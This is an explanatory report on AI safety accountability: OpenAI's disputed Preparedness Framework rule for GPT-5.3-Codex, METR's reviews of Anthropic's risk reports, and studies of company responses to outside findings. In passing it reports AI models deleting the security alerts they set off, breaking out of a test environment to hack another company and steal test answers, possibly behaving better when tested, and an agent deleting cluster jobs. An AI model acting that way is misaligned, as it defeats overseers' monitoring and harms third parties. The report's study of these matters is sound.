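OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in this area. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, the company said it was not sure the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

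Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the accusation and the company's denial on 10 February. The Midas Project is an organised campaign group, unlike the mailing lists and forums, but it had no more access than they do and based its case on two public documents.

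The disputed rule is in a table that lists each capability level, the risk it creates and the safeguards it calls for. For High cyber capability, one listed safeguard is protection against misalignment, at the High standard described in an appendix, for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use by the developer's own staff. That entry has no further condition, but in the risk column OpenAI describes the risk as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

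OpenAI read the two columns together and reasoned that a model that can hack but cannot work alone for long is unlikely to escape or sabotage research, so it does not need safeguards against doing so. The company wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High cyber model needed these safeguards. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

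#### OpenAI's best argument

The safeguard is meant to address the risk that OpenAI had named in the next column. Another table in the framework supports this reading. It covers long-range autonomy separately and requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with that ability is also High or Critical in any tracked area. If High cyber capability were enough by itself, this second rule would add little for models that are good at hacking, though it would still matter for models that are dangerous in biology.

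Some evidence also suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the necessary autonomy. The security company Irregular gave it long, multi-stage hacking scenarios, and it solved none of them. OpenAI told Nolan that its proxy tests and its internal experts' judgement also indicated that the model lacked this autonomy.

#### The critics' best argument

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The appendix that the disputed rule cites supports his reading. In it, OpenAI lists several claims that could show a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability", and suggests supporting that claim with tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously. The lack of autonomy that OpenAI's argument relied on was therefore one way to satisfy the rule, if backed by evidence. It would be odd if it were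 also a reason to ignore the rule.

OpenAI would have struggled to provide that evidence. It admitted in the card that it lacked robust tests of long-range autonomy and "had to lean on proxy evaluations". It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use, which flagged problems only afterward, would not be adequate for a formal report on these safeguards. It might have satisfied the rule with another claim in the appendix, such as strong evidence that the model follows instructions, but the card contains no such case.

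OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but it applied a looser standard to autonomy, relying on the lack of evidence so far that the model had enough. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked sufficient autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously.

Some of the card's results cast doubt on the company's confidence. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work. In one simulated attack, it found a key in a log and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off. The model was following instructions to attack, but getting past monitoring is one of the abilities the disputed rule concerns.

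The most impressive figure, that GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI counted a pass if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries. A model with a 5% chance of success per try would pass such a test 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). A 5% success rate is worrying if a criminal can keep trying, but it does not show that a model can reliably act alone.

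The critics' reading fits the wording better. OpenAI more or less conceded that an ordinary reader would share it when it said the wording could "give the impression" of a general requirement. OpenAI's account of what it meant is still plausible, and a court might well find it reasonable. The Midas Project's fallback argument is that, whatever the wording meant, OpenAI knew it was unclear and should have fixed it before releasing the model.

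### What happened next

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action had become public by early December 2026. That may mean the state rejected the complaint, is still looking into it or never took it up.

OpenAI had already used the card to promise clearer wording, so the complaint did not cause that promise. The Midas Project drew attention to a problem that OpenAI had disclosed, as critics of the Fable 5 card did four months later.

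In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, renewed the February complaint. A model that had run a hacking campaign over a weekend clearly had long-range autonomy, Johnston said, "so where are the safeguards now?" Under OpenAI's own reading of the rule, that question was now hard to avoid. But the incident involved newer models, so it did not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had been autonomous enough in February to require the safeguards.

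Johnston, Calvin and others also thought the models might have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…*, reported that the company did not respond directly to this concern but promised a technical report after a review. Johnston acknowledged that OpenAI's wording left room for argument. One of the two tests for Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was not clear that the flaws in this attack were serious enough.

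OpenAI changed course over the next few weeks. On 18 August it said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model as Critical for the first time. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had a section on testing alignment and closely monitoring behaviour during internal deployment. This is close to what the Midas Project had wanted in February, but OpenAI is much more likely to have made the change because a model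 broke into another company than because of a complaint about a table.

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack itself. For example, the law's duty to report a loss of control applies only if someone dies or is injured. Wiener blamed the governor's decision to veto an earlier, broader bill and sign this one.

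### Whether companies will promise less

A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks embarrassment, which it can usually limit by publishing an explanation. Once the promise is enforceable, the attorney general could argue an outsider's reading of a clause in court. A $1 million penalty is small for a leading AI developer, but an official finding that it broke the law could matter to customers and investors. The safest response for the company's lawyers is to put fewer specific promises in the document that the law covers, because a promise only to "manage misalignment risks appropriately" could not have led to this dispute.

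OpenAI's later documents partly support this worry. On 28 May 2026 the company published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as the company's framework under SB 53. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own practices, including those that go beyond what the law requires.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
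| Model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | No specific rule about misalignment |
| Model that can find and exploit new flaws in many well-defended critical systems | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Large-scale manipulation of the public | Left out | Included, though OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" |

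The new document covers smaller disasters but makes vaguer promises about them. If a case like GPT-5.3-Codex arose again, a critic could no longer point to a misalignment rule in OpenAI's designated legal framework, though the company might still be liable for a misleading statement about its practices. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and it did use that framework to classify Astra. Its reason for having two documents, that the law and the company define catastrophe differently, seems sensible.

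The last row of the table counts against the worry, because it shows that a law specifying a subject can make a company promise more. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It brought manipulation back in the legal document, which it also wrote to comply with a European code of practice that lists manipulation among the risks to assess. The Future of Life Institute also found that five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, although it judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth".

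Companies had begun weakening their promises before SB 53 became law. OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite also let it relax its safeguards under certain conditions if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protection. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), nevertheless credited the rewrite with clearing up a "deeply confused" approach to misuse. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to danger thresholds. Some of the companies made their promises depend on what competitors did. Competition therefore seems enough to explain much of the retreat, but one law in its first year gives too little evidence to separate the law's effect from that of competition.

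Legislators can reduce companies' incentive to write vague frameworks by setting some of the content themselves. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and California may now go further. Members of its legislature introduced several AI bills on 7 December 2026. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that one of them, AB 1, would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Lawmakers also want to station independent safety auditors inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). An auditor with that access could have examined how widely OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex and how the company had judged its autonomy, both of which the Midas Project had to infer from the card.

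## Anthropic's risk reports, read from outside and from inside

Bloggers have studied the public text of Anthropic's risk reports, while METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed some of the same claims with private evidence. Comparing their reviews gives some idea of how much inside access adds. Anthropic wrote its first two full reports in February and August 2026, after a trial run in 2025 that covered only sabotage by its models.

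### The claim about AI speeding up AI research

One risk Anthropic assesses in these reports is automated research. If AI models do most of the work of building better models, progress could become too fast for anyone to keep it safe. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the extreme case from the August report, in which AI improves within a year as much as it would with a thousand to ten billion times more computing power.

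Anthropic wants a warning long before that, so it set a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause, rather than something like extra computing power.

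In August, Anthropic argued that it had not reached this point because its most capable internal model, called Model 2, still could not replace its research staff. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test that asks models to diagnose problems Anthropic's researchers had already solved, and Anthropic thought a full replacement would need to score about 85%. The company also tracked its models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported Anthropic's conclusion that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk "low", with less confidence than before.

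"Twice as fast" can mean twice the earlier pace or twice the pace without AI. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, and that 3 of the 15 extra points come from hiring more people. The pace has doubled, but without AI the index would rise by 18 points a year, so AI has multiplied the pace by only 1.67. The company can then truthfully say that AI has not doubled its pace, even though a critic would be right that the pace has doubled.

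### What readers of the public text found

Mowshowitz read all 186 pages. He was glad that Anthropic had disclosed so much, but the chapter on misaligned AI made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments.

Mowshowitz objected most strongly to the claim that Anthropic had considered the threats that matter. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could do great harm, such as poisoning the training data of later models, and explains why each is unlikely. He argued that a company that has prepared for eight dangers has shown little about how it would cope with a ninth. Anthropic's list covered deliberate harm, but OpenAI's models had just done a lot of damage as a side effect of pursuing other goals. This is the open-lid objection from the kettle example, and it also requires no private data.

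Anthropic also argued that its monitoring would probably catch a misbehaving model. Mowshowitz replied that the company had not noticed its models had unintended internet access during some tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

He also spotted an apparent contradiction. Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". In one of those arguments, Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that its overall rating excluded engineered misalignment, but then the rating would be incomplete.

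Readers can also check the published numbers on new biological weapons. Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group would try to make one, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would then release the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and the high ones give 1 in 500. Mowshowitz found overall estimates in the report of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which fits if there are ten such groups. He asked how many groups Anthropic had in mind and thought its inputs were too low given the historical record, though he accepted its overall rating of "low" for now.

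#### Eleven months without a filter

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post by a security writer on the site rud.is, focuses more on the incidents than on the ratings. It describes a gap in Anthropic's biological misuse filters that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters blocked nothing in conversations with people whom outside vendors had hired to give feedback on Anthropic's models. These conversations involved about 50,000 people and roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged.

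Anthropic itself disclosed the gap. It had searched the conversations it still held and found no evidence of worrying misuse. It also argued that serious help with a weapon takes repeated contact over weeks. But the 133 million exchanges average about 2,660 per person, which means many of these people did have repeated contact, though nearly all of them were presumably doing their jobs.

After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its February risk rating for known biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low", so by its own later judgement the February report had understated the risk. Nobody reading that report could have noticed, because Anthropic had not yet discovered the gap.

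The writer was less convincing about monitoring. The writer attributes the incidents behind the higher misalignment rating to internal traffic that Anthropic sampled very thinly. But the UK AI Security Institute ran the test in the main incident, and it isn't clear that Anthropic's checks on its own staff would have covered that test.

As with its system cards, Anthropic itself had reported most of the specific failures that both readers discussed. The readers also usually had to rely on Anthropic to tell them how much each failure mattered.

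| What Anthropic disclosed | What readers had to take on trust |
|---|---|
| Biological misuse filters did not cover 50,000 vendor workers for eleven months | That its later search would have found any misuse |
| An AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster | That this was an accident, which Anthropic had no monitoring record to confirm |
| In up to 5.1% of training episodes for one model, scoring took account of the model's written-out reasoning, which can teach a model to disguise it | That Anthropic has now found every source of the error |
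| Ten controls protect its models from theft | Which six of the ten have caveats that Anthropic redacted, and how serious those are |
| AI speeds up its research, but by less than a factor of two | The scores and estimates behind that figure |

Anthropic called its list of failures a "representative sample", so readers cannot tell how many it left out. Mowshowitz also found several claims hard to evaluate from outside, especially those about how the models were trained. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not, and he thought it should ask for one next time.

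### What METR saw in its earlier reviews

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk alongside an internal review and a review by METR. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, a draft of the internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and answers to METR's questions in writing and in interviews. METR compared the public and private texts and found that the redactions were small, clearly marked and on balance justified, which an ordinary reader could not have confirmed. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it doubted Anthropic could rule out bad reasoning simple enough for a model to do without writing it down.

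An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic had dealt with some of the problems, though METR had also found new ones. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic added details about how Claude Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Few of the critics in the earlier cases could point to a documented change like this.

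In early 2026 METR reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR was more confident in its conclusion because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

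#### A survey of 16 employees

The February risk report rated the risk from automated research as very low. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to remain informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it met that threshold.

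METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer employees could choose was a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have ticked that box and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR wanted an option for a chance below 1%, or for respondents to enter their own percentage. It also wanted more respondents. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of staff and had all answered no, as many as 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed (at 95% confidence).

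Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and later wrote that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Following up only the answers that suggest danger can bias the result. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not said. The Opus 4.6 system card publicly described the five changed answers, but finding the missing one required private correspondence.

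METR could have made its broader objection without special access. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but METR objected that AI could speed up research enormously without doing so, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction. In August Anthropic also reported on the pace of progress, but it had already been monitoring that in the spring, so METR's review may not have been the reason.

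METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence Anthropic gave for it inadequate. Zach Stein-Perlman also made that complaint about system cards. METR agreed partly because of its own tests, and partly because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a field of science during months of public use.

#### Why METR published two versions

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and two versions of its review on 27 April. The first version assessed the report as it stood, and the second assessed the revised report that METR expected from Anthropic. The second left out two issues, including the miscounted answer. METR published both and recommended that people read the original version. If it had published only the second, readers might not have learned that the report had contained the mistake or that a reviewer had found it.

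The vendor workers' filters were still off when METR began its review, but the review did not cover the February chapters on biological and chemical weapons.

### The November assessment

METR had much greater access in the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on unreleased models, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

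METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

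In its separate review of the August report, METR concluded that Anthropic had understated how much AI had accelerated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the claim. Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet sped up research "by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible" the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

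Anthropic's public sentence may have been true. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.67, as in the earlier example. But Anthropic left out its doubts about a figure that close to the threshold. As with the two limits for MCAS, only someone who had seen both documents could find the discrepancy.

The correction came about 12 weeks after the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

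In the week METR published, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its amended S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than observations of current models. METR may have hastened this, but Anthropic already thought it was close to the threshold, so it is hard to give METR the credit.

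### Whether public readers had said so earlier

In November 2025, forum member wunan relayed a complaint from Hjalmar Wijk in *wunan's shortform* that Anthropic had published very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's tests of research ability were nearly saturated, and heavy users of its model reported a median twofold boost to their own work, though Wijk suspected these users were exaggerating.

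Even accurate reports from staff would not settle how fast a company's models improve. By October 2026, Anthropic's employees were saying in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work of producing a new model by a factor of 12, but not the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs. The total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, so the pace only doubles. Before the August report, Thomas Kwa of METR had tried to model this relationship from Anthropic's published figures, but some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

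Mowshowitz doubted the August claim soon after it appeared. He found it hard to reconcile the progress he was seeing with Anthropic's graph, which implied that AI was not yet speeding things up much. He was right to be suspicious, but gave no estimate of his own. Other well-informed people had guessed too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

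Someone who looked only at the public evidence from released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz thought the scores of unreleased models ruled that out. Anthropic did publish some of the trend before METR's assessment came out, in system cards that reported speed-ups of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7.

### The price of access

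METR gave up some control over what it could publish in each of these reviews.

| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research (April 2026) | Private supplement, survey questions, answers to METR's queries | Could redact or veto the review; did neither |
| August report, misalignment (October 2026) | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could redact or veto the review; did neither |
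| Acceleration at Anthropic (November 2026) | Scores of unreleased models, internal metrics, about 15 interviews | Could redact anything non-public; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made minor changes to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion. Reviewers who might face a veto could still soften a draft before the company sees it, though nothing suggests that METR did so.

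By November, METR had access to far more valuable information but could share much less of it. It listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but according to Brinsa, it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic could also turn down individual requests for information, and METR needs the company's goodwill if it wants access again.

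Evaluators also depend on a company's employees. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals might have discouraged open disagreement on safety.

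Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share. An outsider can't tell without seeing the messages and the policy. But employees at any AI company now have a reason to be careful about what they tell METR, and METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on interviews.

### Whether evaluators should publish their evidence

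Two weeks before the dismissals, Cotra, who works at METR, proposed a partial remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" AI companies' safety claims, because most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. She thinks evaluators should investigate such questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

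Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety work, which they seldom share in private for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists who do not profit from faster progress could join the debate about standards. The public could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Two days after METR's assessment came out, the LessWrong member dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph without its trend lines and with different selections of models. The data also fitted a jump with the first Mythos model followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. That rate is within METR's range and still implies an acceleration. But dprkay could test only the scores that Anthropic had let METR publish, and wrote that METR had not been allowed to share "almost any of the relevant data".

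Anthropic redacted the rest on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them for the same reason. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, but the argument for them is serious if the danger is that AI improves too fast. Anthropic also kept specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public report so that they would not end up in search engines or in the training data of future models. The rud.is writer thought this reasonable.

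Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some things. The disagreement is over how much to redact, and it is hardest to settle for research on acceleration. She wants competitors to learn from published evidence about safety, but they could also use evidence of what makes Anthropic's research faster to speed up their own. An evaluator can publish a method for testing a monitor without revealing how to train a better model, but may not be able to show why progress has doubled without revealing some of the causes.

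Mowshowitz endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then see the full report without Anthropic's rivals seeing it. They would need experts to explain it, though, and METR's staff are among the few outsiders who have worked with the data.

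## What studies show about when companies respond to outside findings

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often companies act on outside findings. In November 2026, Harvard researchers instead started with a list of findings about AI, including forgotten ones, and looked for company responses. Economists and security specialists had already gathered related evidence about corporate fraud and software flaws.

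### What happened to 211 worrying findings

For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler reviewed 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and kept those that were adverse and empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. That left 211 findings, of which 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

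| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse and possibly hazardous | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Significant risk | 179 | 85% of the 211 |
| Significant, with a specific documented company response | 25 | 14% of the 179 |
| Significant, without one | 154 | 86% of the 179 |
| Taken up in policy | 40 | 19% of the 211 |
| Followed by binding action | 1 | 0.5% of the 211 |

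The researchers defined a company response narrowly. The company had to publicly document a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The mitigation also had to be proportionate to the risk. A promise to investigate did not count, nor did a public argument that the evaluators were wrong, even a good one.

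Using the developers' own frameworks to identify hazards was shrewd, because a company can hardly call a danger unimportant after promising to manage it. But the count then depends on which hazards companies chose to include. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so whether a finding about mass manipulation qualifies may depend on which company's framework the researchers consult and when they consult it.

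### What the 86% leaves out

The 86% of problems without a documented response is the most that companies can have ignored, and the true share could be much lower. If the companies had fixed 100 of the 179 problems but credited an evaluator for only 25, the study would report the same 86% as if they had fixed 25 and ignored the rest.

Boeing did not credit Peter Lemme when it redesigned MCAS, and Anthropic did not name any critic when it reversed its hidden safeguard on Fable 5. If the researchers had coded these cases, they might well have had to record no response in either.

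Companies and evaluators also have reasons to keep quiet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, outside evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts whose terms the public and regulators rarely saw. An evaluator might get a flaw fixed but have no right to say so. Companies also often updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them, so outsiders could not check whether a fix still worked after the update.

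Companies also had less than four months to respond to a finding from August 2026 before the study came out on 18 November, but they had years to respond to one from 2023. The researchers did not set out to verify every finding, and a company did nothing wrong if it ignored a mistaken one.

The larger gap for judging informal communities is that the reports came only from institutes, academics and evaluators. Forum posts were not eligible, and there seems to be no comparable count for forums and blogs. Companies may respond to these less often, since a pseudonymous member has less standing than a government institute. But forum members can also be customers, as many of Fable 5's critics were, and they sometimes ask for changes that are easy to make.

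*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving roughly two outside evaluations per card. The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive funding from the developers they help to evaluate.

### Software vendors and the threat of publication

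Software companies have long dealt with uninvited critics. Someone who finds a security flaw in a program can tell the vendor privately, publish it, or tell the vendor and set a date for publishing it. People who favour publication think vendors put off repairs until their customers know about the flaw. Their opponents reply that criminals also learn about the flaw when it is published.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, measured how publishing a flaw affected the time vendors took to release a repair, or patch. They combined records from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to vendors, with records from SecurityFocus. SecurityFocus was a website that also ran Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers published flaws, so part of the evidence comes from close to the kind of community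 discussed here.

The study estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch on any given day. If a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch were 2%, the average wait would be 50 days. Raising that chance by 137% would make it 4.74% and cut the average wait to 21 days. The 2% is invented, but the resulting difference fits the study's other main estimate, that instant disclosure brings the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, published in 2010, reported that disclosure raised the patching rate to nearly two and a half times its earlier level, and found consistent results in a second data set.

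Arora and colleagues found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner, and that open-source vendors were quicker than others. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that had not gone through CERT/CC. The researchers suggested this was because CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors, and because vendors valued its analysis. An outsider with a correct finding may do better by sending it through someone the company already listens to.

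Nobody assigned flaws at random to be published or kept private, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustment. If researchers report the worst flaws privately and vendors fix those first, raw averages can make private reporting look faster even if publication speeds up patches. The study also measured how soon a patch appeared, not how much harm followed. Publication that speeds up a patch by a month can still leave customers worse off if criminals use the flaw in the meantime.

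Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) reported in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that vendors reacted faster when there was legislative pressure. They modelled patch times using the US government's vulnerability database, its computer emergency team's records and vendors' websites.

Publishing a software flaw puts pressure on the vendor partly because the flaw was secret and attackers can use it. A blogger who points out a weak inference in a public system card lacks this leverage, because the post reveals no secret and gives attackers nothing to exploit. The software evidence therefore applies better to someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards than to someone like Zach Stein-Perlman, who criticises the reasoning in the documents.

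### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Fraud is a harder test for outsiders because the people committing it try to hide it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) studied reported frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They found most cases through shareholder lawsuits, excluded suits that looked frivolous, and identified who first exposed each fraud. The final version of the study has 216 cases.

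| Who revealed the fraud (2007 version) | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Media | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6% |
| Everyone else | 31% |

The SEC, the US financial regulator, uncovered far fewer corporate frauds than journalists did. Before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, following a run of accounting scandals, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud discovered only 35% of the cases. Afterwards their share rose to slightly more than half. According to *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, NBER's summary of the paper, no single type of person accounted for more than 20% of the cases.

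The table has no row for amateurs, so it doesn't show that they succeed. Employees had inside knowledge, industry regulators could demand documents, and a journalist's story may begin with a tip from an employee. The people most like members of an expert mailing list are probably the analysts and short sellers under "everyone else", who read published accounts for a living. Short sellers also make money if the share price falls, whereas someone who finds a flaw in a safety case usually gets only praise.

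In their published article, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that reputational incentives to reveal fraud were generally weak, except for journalists. Money worked better. In health care, an employee who reports fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41% of health-care frauds and 14% of those in other industries, according to the October 2009 draft (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009). In the 2007 version, they found no sign that such rewards had led to more frivolous suits.

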